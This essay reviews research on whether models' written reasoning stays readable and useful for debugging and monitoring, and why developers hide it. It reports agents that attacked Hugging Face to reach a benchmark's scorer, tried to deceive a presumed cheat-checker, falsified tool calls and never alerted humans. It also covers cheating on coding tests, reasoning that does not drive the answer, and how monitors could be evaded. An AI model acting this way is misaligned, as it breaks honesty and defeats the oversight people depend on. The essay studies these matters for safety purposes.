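The most favourable result comes from *LLM4Trust* (2026), a paper on using language models to estimate how far one party should trust another. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by about 29% and their confidence by about 25%. However, the model wrote these explanations for a reader, as part of its answer. The result shows that people can benefit from written explanations, but a model that reasoned unreadably could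 still write them afterwards.

### Finding the fault in a failed run

People who build applications on a model are usually in a better position than participants in the trust experiments. They learn from a test or a complaint that a run has failed, then read the CoT to find out why, as nostalgebraist did with Claude. Those experiments didn't cover this use because participants couldn't change a prompt and try again.

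Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) diagnosed errors in CoTs, a task closer to a builder's. Some began with the model's plan, others looked for key assumptions and results, and one searched the passages where the model repeated itself. Long CoTs overloaded them, and they had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off. To check a doubtful step, they searched the web or relied on their own knowledge. These accounts suggest why a readable CoT may shorten a repair by less than one would hope, since a builder still has to find the relevant line and then look outside the CoT to see whether it is wrong.

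Finding that line can be very hard. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a CoT mattered and then tested whether a reader could tell from the text. They stopped a model before a given step, let it finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. They then did the same from just after the step. If s is the text so far and a is the next step, the step's importance is

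$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where V is the chance of reaching that answer before the step and Q is the chance after it. A step counted as consequential if the researchers were at least 95% sure that it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning included two sentences about a possible mistake. The first was about the problem setup, and nothing changed. The second was about the coordinates of a point. It led the model to a sign error, and the model's chance of reaching the final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. A reader who hadn't seen what followed would have had no reason to think one sentence mattered more than the other. Consequential steps made up only about 2% of all steps in the main experiments, which tested a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems.

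The readers in this study were language models. Without special training, even the best of them were very poor at identifying consequential steps. Du and colleagues then trained models to do this and looked at the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated most important. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, 55–60% of those steps were consequential, close to the maximum of about 61% that measurement noise allowed. In responses that ended in a right answer, only 8–16% were, although the maximum was 72%.

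Du and colleagues take this as a warning against treating readable text as an explanation of the model. The results are more encouraging for builders than that warning suggests, because builders mostly read failed runs, where the trained critics did well. But part of this success may be trivial, because the consequential step in failed runs was often the one that stated the final answer, and that step is easy to find. A builder can learn from it that the model jumped to its answer instead of working towards it, but not what the model should have done.

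The measure also leaves out steps that a reader needs in order to check the logic. If a model evaluating a long logical expression would get it right from any point in its CoT, every step scores zero, including those the result depends on. A reader could still use these steps to verify the answer or to spot where a similar run went wrong.

Some steps may serve neither purpose. When Du and colleagues added a hint to everyday moral dilemmas, the share of CoTs with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The model followed the hint 95% of the time, so someone reading its reasoning would usually have been reading text that didn't affect the verdict. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found a similar problem in nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which often kept writing out reasoning after their internal states showed that they had settled on an answer.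 A builder who edits a prompt to fix such a passage would be fixing text that didn't determine the answer.

Builders can also leave the reading to a language model. Prompt optimisers such as GEPA (2025) have a model study the records of earlier runs and rewrite the prompt. These records can include tool calls, error messages and outputs as well as reasoning, so an improved prompt doesn't show that the CoT helped. To measure the reasoning's contribution, a researcher would have to run the optimiser twice on the same records, once with the reasoning deleted.

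Whether reading the CoT helps people fix a fault probably depends on the kind of fault. If an agent passes a date to a program in the wrong format, the error message is enough to fix it. But if a prompt uses "account" to mean both a customer and a login, and the agent closes the wrong one, the tool log shows a valid command that ran without errors. The CoT may then be the only record of the misunderstanding.

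### Whether a weaker model can follow

A builder or developer who delegates the reading will often use a smaller, cheaper model than the one that wrote the CoT. Roytburg and colleagues tested whether small models can use the reasoning of larger ones. They collected 84,396 CoTs from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school admission puzzles. They gave two small models increasing portions of a successful CoT, from the first 2% to the whole in steps of 2%, and had them finish the problem each time. A CoT's transfer utility is the small models' average success rate across these cut-offs.

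A high score therefore means that the CoT becomes useful early and stays useful. The researchers also checked how well a small monitor could tell correct maths CoTs from incorrect ones. They measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if the monitor raises false alarms or misses errors. They tested the monitor both on errors planted by another model and on the models' own errors.

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer utility, rank out of 12 | Monitor's F1, planted errors | Monitor's F1, the model's own errors |
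|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The most accurate model wrote CoTs that the small models could barely use. Emmons and colleagues' graders had given GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 almost equal, near-perfect legibility scores, so a CoT that a strong grader finds clear may still skip steps that a weaker reader needs.

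Roytburg and colleagues see a trade-off between accuracy and transfer utility in current models, and report a correlation of −0.39. This claim seems too strong, because the overall ranks of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. Magistral-Small came last for transfer utility but only seventh for accuracy. Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for transfer utility, so a capable model can evidently write reasoning that a much weaker one can use.

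Length explains part of the difference. Longer CoTs generally had higher transfer utility, which fits OpenAI's finding that longer CoTs are easier to monitor, but the ranking stayed similar after the researchers adjusted for length. Models with higher transfer utility were also much easier to monitor on maths, but on the science questions this link disappeared after the same adjustment. The researchers suggest this is because a small monitor can recheck the arithmetic in a CoT but can't verify a chemistry fact it hasn't learned.

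No people took part in these tests. Unlike a small model, a person might get bored reading a 4,000-token CoT, but a person may also have expert knowledge that the model lacks. The best CoT for an automated monitor could therefore be tedious for a human user, and a developer may have to choose which reader to prioritize.

### Explaining an incident

Developers also read CoTs for other reasons. For example, a developer can learn from the cheating that Baker and colleagues detected which coding tests accept a fake solution. In a much larger case, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw CoTs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their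 findings.

The agents attacked Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Their CoTs suggested that they mainly wanted access to the program that would score them, or information about it, though their actions alone might have suggested that they wanted to steal the answers. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, 97 wrote about wanting this access or information, and 89 wrote about finding solutions or other agents' records. Most mentioned both, so these counts don't show which mattered more. A model classified the primary motive as the scorer for around 60% of the agents and as solutions or records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues found the two motives hard to separate and had no time to check the classifications in detail.

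The reasoning also pointed to faults in the test. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs are impossible to exploit in the way the instructions require. Agents given these tasks often worked this out and looked for ways to cheat. They believed the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating and put enormous effort into deceiving it, but OpenAI wasn't using that kind of scorer. An engineer with only the tool logs would have struggled to explain why agents kept working on ways to fake evidence that nobody would examine.

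Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Only three to six appear to have considered alerting a human, and none tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Giving agents a channel for reporting and telling them about it would be a simple change that might help with the second problem. A record of actions alone would show that no agent raised the alarm, but not that some had considered it and saw no way to do it.

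Some of this evidence came from about 63,000 messages that the agents had sent to one another, many of them stating plans and requests. The investigators didn't repeat the analysis without the CoTs, so they didn't measure how much the reasoning added. In one respect, the CoTs were more reliable than the logs. The agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests, but they showed little sign of disguising their reasoning. One agent wrote in its CoT that a falsified call had worked. Investigators can't count on this in future, since a model that expects people to read its reasoning may learn to disguise that too.

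Reading on this scale was also expensive. The three researchers used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, about $300 for each transcript, though some of it went on analysing the messages. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, which is far too long for anyone to read even if each sentence of the CoT is legible, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, so they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They could check short excerpts themselves, but found these hard to interpret without a lot of context.

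The investigation's scope didn't include how the agents had come to behave this way. According to The Decoder, METR has called for broader independent reviews that would establish how an agent's reasoning evolved during an incident and look for the training runs that reinforced the misbehaviour. Investigators would need access to the developer's training records as well as the CoTs.

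## Why developers hide reasoning, and whether competition keeps it readable

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the full text of their models' reasoning from customers, and Anthropic now shows less than it did in early 2025. OpenAI did give raw CoTs to the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Yet if reading a model's reasoning is as useful as nostalgebraist found, a developer that shows it to customers should win business from one that hides it.

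### What customers can see

OpenAI has hidden the raw CoT since it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Anthropic showed the raw CoT of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so nostalgebraist could read Claude's reasoning but not o3-mini's. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that the Claude 4 models returned a summary instead, with a more detailed opening intended to help customers improve their prompts. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, a guide from April 2026, says that Claude Mythos Preview returns no reasoning text unless the customer asks for a summary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the same default applies to Opus 4.7 and later models, and no setting returns the raw CoT.

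OpenAI and Google also provide summaries only on request, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking*. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify its identity first. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, by contrast, has all the text it produces. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host gpt-oss to return the raw CoT by default, but says OpenAI's own hosted models won't offer this "for the time being".

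| Model | Shown by default | The most a customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet at launch | Full text | Full text |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | Summary |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later | Nothing | Summary |
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models | Nothing | Summary |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3 | Nothing | Summary |
| gpt-oss (open weights) | Full text | Full text |

All three companies charge for the full reasoning, including the part customers can't read. They also provide it in encrypted form, so a customer's program can send it back and the model can continue from where it stopped.

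### Distillation and the other reasons for hiding it

The main commercial argument for hiding a CoT is that a rival could train its own model on the text, which is called distillation. A CoT is better training material than a bare answer because it contains the working. Two of Sullivan and Koller's three small models learned more from worked solutions than from rewards for correct answers. A leading model's CoTs would give a rival worked solutions to the hardest problems current models can solve, and these are hard to get any other way. Legibility probably increases the risk, since a weaker model should learn more easily from reasoning it can follow.

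Even a small risk of copying can cancel out the benefit of showing the CoT. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from a model and expects visible reasoning to add 1%, or $100 million. If it also sees a 10% chance that rivals will copy enough to take 10% of its revenue, the expected loss is also $100 million. The company with the best model has the most to lose from copying, while a company that is behind or gives its weights away has much less to protect. This fits the pattern in the table.

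Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid o1-preview's CoT mainly to protect it from "supervision pressure" and only secondarily to prevent distillation. If millions of customers can read a model's reasoning, some will complain about thoughts that are rude, wrong or alarming. The developer will then be tempted to train those thoughts away, and the model may learn to leave them out while behaving just as before. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (not Korbak and colleagues' paper of the same title), declines to recommend public disclosure of CoTs for the same reason.

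Pachocki was describing his own company's motives two years after the decision. A developer worried about either problem would hide the CoT, so we can't tell from OpenAI's conduct which reason mattered more. But the argument about supervision pressure is plausible, and it complicates the case for a surplus. Some participants in the LessWrong thread hoped companies would both leave CoTs unpolished and show them to users. If customers' complaints lead to polishing, a company may not be able to do both for long.

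Other explanations are brief. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites "safety" as the reason customers see only a summary of o3 and o4-mini's reasoning. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse, but doesn't specify what kind. Several of its newer models may refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer, with the refusal labeled "reasoning_extraction". That would fit a concern about distillation, though Anthropic doesn't name one. It lets customers omit even the summary so that the answer starts to appear sooner. Google gives no reason in its guide. Even when a developer hides a CoT, outsiders can sometimes recover part of it.

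Some customers have complained. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output*, a Hacker News discussion from June 2026, one person objected to "not being able to read the tokens you are paying for". Another wondered whether Anthropic feared distillation or didn't want to be responsible for unvetted text. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, customers reported that the summaries they requested often came back empty, and one had wanted them for debugging. The people on OpenAI's forum were asking for working summaries, not the raw CoT. These few self-selected comments show that some customers want to read the reasoning, but they aren't evidence that many would change supplier over it.

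### What a summary keeps

A summary should preserve some of the benefit of reading the full reasoning. Google advises customers who get an unexpected response to study the summary, see how the model broke down the task, and correct the prompt. nostalgebraist did something similar with the full text. It is less clear that summaries help people judge whether an answer is right. Palod and colleagues concluded that only arguments for and against the answer helped with this, but their experiment was too small to rank summaries against raw CoTs.

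A summary of a model's CoT is likely to be better at revealing a misunderstood task than a skipped step. If a prompt is ambiguous and the model picks the wrong meaning, even a short summary will probably mention its choice. But suppose a model has to check 40 invoices against a ledger, checks 12, and assumes the rest are fine. The raw CoT shows that it stopped at the twelfth invoice. A summary would reveal this if it included "checks the first dozen invoices", but not if it only included "checks the invoices against the ledger and finds no errors". The problem nostalgebraist had was closer to a skipped step.

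Anthropic uses a different model to write its summaries, so a reader also has to trust a second model's account of the first model's reasoning. Anthropic says the summaries preserve the key ideas, but Mythos Preview no longer provides the more detailed openings that Anthropic described as "particularly helpful for prompt engineering purposes" on earlier models.

nostalgebraist would have trouble repeating his diagnosis on a current Claude model. He read the raw CoT and varied the limit on its length. From Opus 4.7 onwards, customers can do neither, because the newer models reject a token budget for thinking. A customer can raise the effort setting, which Anthropic describes as soft guidance, or set a maximum for reasoning and answer together, which can cut reasoning short but can't make it longer. The number of reasoning tokens is still available from OpenAI, so a customer who already suspects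 that a model is stopping early can check its length. Newer models may also make this particular mistake less often.

### Why a hidden chain of thought is still worth keeping legible

Developers can still read the reasoning they hide from customers. OpenAI monitors complete runs of Astra inside the company, including the CoTs, and the system alerts people who can stop the work. It also compares models by running them on copies of past tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If those flags depend on the CoT, some of the drop may come from Astra writing less for the monitor to read. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its CoT monitoring.

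These uses give a developer a reason to keep the CoT legible even if no customer sees it. But customers of hosted models can no longer reward legibility directly, because they see only summaries, and a good summarising model could write a fluent summary of clipped or garbled reasoning. A customer might eventually notice that one company's summaries are less accurate, but would find it hard to tell whether the reasoning or the summariser was at fault. Legibility therefore depends mostly on how much the developer values being able to oversee its models.

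### The argument from habit

nostalgebraist expected the surplus to disappear once models were so capable that human readers had nothing useful to add, but he argued that the industry would have settled into a habit by then. As long as people can still improve a model's work by reading its CoT, the most useful models will be ones with legible CoTs, and developers will adopt them as standard practice. Nobody will notice exactly when readers stop helping, so nobody will have a reason to change the practice at that moment. The first model past that point will therefore probably still reason legibly, and people will get at least one chance to monitor a strongly superhuman model before anyone builds one that is harder to read.

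This is an argument from path dependence, the tendency of an earlier choice to persist after the reasons for it have gone. It gives reason to expect only one opportunity. A model with a legible CoT can still be hard to monitor, as Google DeepMind reported of Gemini 4 Argon, so the prediction could come true and help overseers less than nostalgebraist hoped.

Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose that four developers each have a 5% chance of abandoning legible CoTs with each new generation of models, that they never go back, and that the threshold is five generations away. If giving up legibility has no effect on who gets there first, only the eventual winner has to have kept it, and the chance of a legible first model is

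$$0.95^{5} \approx 0.77$$

If a developer that gives up legibility is certain to get there first, all four have to hold out for all five generations:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

An equally strong habit can therefore lead to very different odds in the two cases, depending heavily on whether unreadable reasoning helps a company take the lead.

The argument also treats the threshold as a single point visible only in hindsight. Reading CoTs will probably stop being useful for some tasks well before others. People might have little to add to a model's proofs but still catch its misunderstandings of what a client wants. A developer can test whether reading helps by giving its engineers the CoTs for some failed runs and not for others. If reading didn't help in mathematics, the developer could train a specialised model to reason in some other way for mathematics alone. Existing monitors and tests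 would still make switching difficult, so some of the inertia that nostalgebraist described would remain.

### Whether users' gains reach the developer

The habit can form the way nostalgebraist described only if developers profit from what users gain. His own experience supports this, since he moved a task from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's because Anthropic's was easier to work with. But Anthropic later withdrew the raw text and, on its newer models, the length control that had made the difference. Anthropic knows far more than outsiders about what its customers use and pay for, so its decision is evidence that it expected visible reasoning to bring in less than it would cost.

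A developer's decision to hide its models' CoTs doesn't show that users gained little from reading them. A builder who reads the CoT and fixes a prompt in one hour instead of five keeps most of that benefit, and may pay the developer less, because a prompt that works needs fewer attempts. The developer profits only if the saving leads the builder to do more work with the model or to choose it over another. Once the leading companies all hide their CoTs, customers can't easily punish one by switching to another. They can move to an open-weight model, but only if they accept any difference in ability.

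Customers may also care more about finished work than about seeing how it was done. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Astra's users are delighted by how much it can complete with very little human intervention, while safety experts worry that it writes out less of its reasoning. This is only one journalist's account, but it suggests that users can be happy with a model even when they see less of how it works.

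### Agents that work without a reader

In the break-even calculation, a readable model had no advantage when nobody could step in, unless engineers studied its failures afterwards. Companies increasingly use agents in settings where nobody can step in, and the agents can produce far more reasoning than anyone has time to read. Astral Codex Ten says developers separated the CoT from the answer partly because few users want to read hundreds of pages of intermediate results.

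Developers can also keep users informed without showing them any CoT. Anthropic offers a setting that hides a model's reasoning but returns short progress updates between its uses of tools. In Anthropic's example, the model reports "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token" and then says which file it is about to edit. A programmer can use messages like this to notice when the model is making a mistake. But the model writes these updates for a reader, so a developer is likely to train it to make them useful and pleasant. A model that reasoned in vectors could write them too. As customers rely more on progress updates, their satisfaction depends less on a legible CoT.

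Unattended agents also create a new demand for readable reasoning, because they can cause damage while nobody is watching and so need a monitor. In TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*, Oleksandr Yaremchuk of the security company Manifold claims that many organisations still use an agent's reasoning to audit what it does, and that this is becoming less reliable with each release. His company has an interest in the subject, and customers of the leading hosted models can audit only summaries. Developers can use the full text, and OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's tool use. The benefit of readable reasoning seems to be moving from the person who debugs a prompt to the company responsible for the agent. That could give developers a reason to keep reasoning readable, but a company that monitors mainly with other models may be satisfied with reasoning that those models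 can follow and people can't.

### Whether a rival can gain more by giving it up

nostalgebraist's prediction also assumes that no rival gets a larger advantage from reasoning without words. Published gains from latent reasoning are modest so far, and no leading developer is known to have replaced the written CoT. The reaction to Astra still shows how uncertain developers are about one another. When The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", a statement that *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes. His concern seems to have been that rivals who believed OpenAI had given up readable reasoning might do the same. If commercial pressure reliably favoured legible models, a mistaken report would be unlikely to start such a race.

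Readability can also decline without any company choosing a new architecture. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Pachocki expects CoT monitoring to become harder even without changes like recurrent depth, though he thinks OpenAI can take steps to strengthen it. Habit makes developers less likely to abandon readable CoT deliberately, but it does little to prevent gradual changes that nobody decided on.

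Safety work can also make reasoning less readable, as it apparently did with o3's repetitions. OpenAI used the training technique even though it obviously damaged legibility, so one author of the paper on o3's vocabulary expects developers to keep accepting such damage when doing so makes a product safer. The evidence comes from one model, but it suggests that readable reasoning can compete with other things a developer wants from the same training run, a possibility nostalgebraist's argument leaves out.

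Developers adopted readable reasoning because it made models better, as nostalgebraist's argument requires. Astral Codex Ten describes the CoT as a pure capabilities measure that happened to be very good for safety. But this history also gives nostalgebraist's critics some support, because developers might drop readable reasoning if something else worked better, unless they had committed to keeping it.

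### Commitments and lapses

Several developers have made such commitments in cautious terms. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers avoid training CoTs to "look nice" and prefer architectures that need a written CoT for long reasoning until researchers can read a model's internal states equally well. It suggests that a developer might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capible but its CoT much less legible, which would mean deliberately accepting a monitorability tax. But the Forum introduces its recommendations on training and architecture with "all else equal", and allows other considerations to override several of them. It doesn't say how large a gain in capability would justify losing a legible CoT.

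OpenAI has gone further. Pachocki says that since o1-preview it has tried not to supervise the reasoning process. TechRadar reports that at Astra's launch he promised OpenAI would not accept a loss of monitoring ability "beyond a certain level" and would "withhold scaling" until it regained enough confidence. In his 6 September essay, he proposed that developers build safety cases for more capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He also wants widely mandated safety standards for continued development, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

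A developer that had to make such a case before it could train or release a stronger model would have a commercial reason to keep its CoTs informative, even if no customer read them. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly what its "certain level" is. It released Astra after measuring a clear decline in monitorability, so the limit must be below Astra's level, but outsiders can't tell how far below. A company that sets its own limit can also move it under pressure from a rival, and Pachocki's proposal for enforcement by others is a response to this weakness.

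Public measurements make it somewhat harder for developers to abandon readable reasoning unnoticed. OpenAI has released data and code from its monitorability tests so that other developers can report comparable results, and has added results to its existing reports on o3, GPT-5 and two later models. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Pachocki co-authored the paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish such evaluations. According to the same article, the European Union's code of practice turns this kind of report into a filing to the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models. A regulator would then learn from the filing that monitorability had fallen, even if customers never noticed.

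Developers have also broken their own rule by accident. During reinforcement learning, many of them use graders, language models that read a record of what a model did and score it. If a grader that should see only the final answer also receives the CoT, training puts the CoT under the pressure that OpenAI's rule is meant to prevent. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded CoTs in some of the training for its recent models, and Anthropic has also accidentally exposed the CoTs of some of its models to reward.

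OpenAI investigated whether the mistake had damaged monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis after discussing it with staff at both organisations. The review is more reassuring than OpenAI's analysis alone, but it relied on evidence that OpenAI had produced. Hiding CoTs from customers did not help prevent these lapses, because the pressure came from graders inside the companies. Customers who see only summaries would also have been unlikely to notice if a model had begun to leave things out of its CoT.
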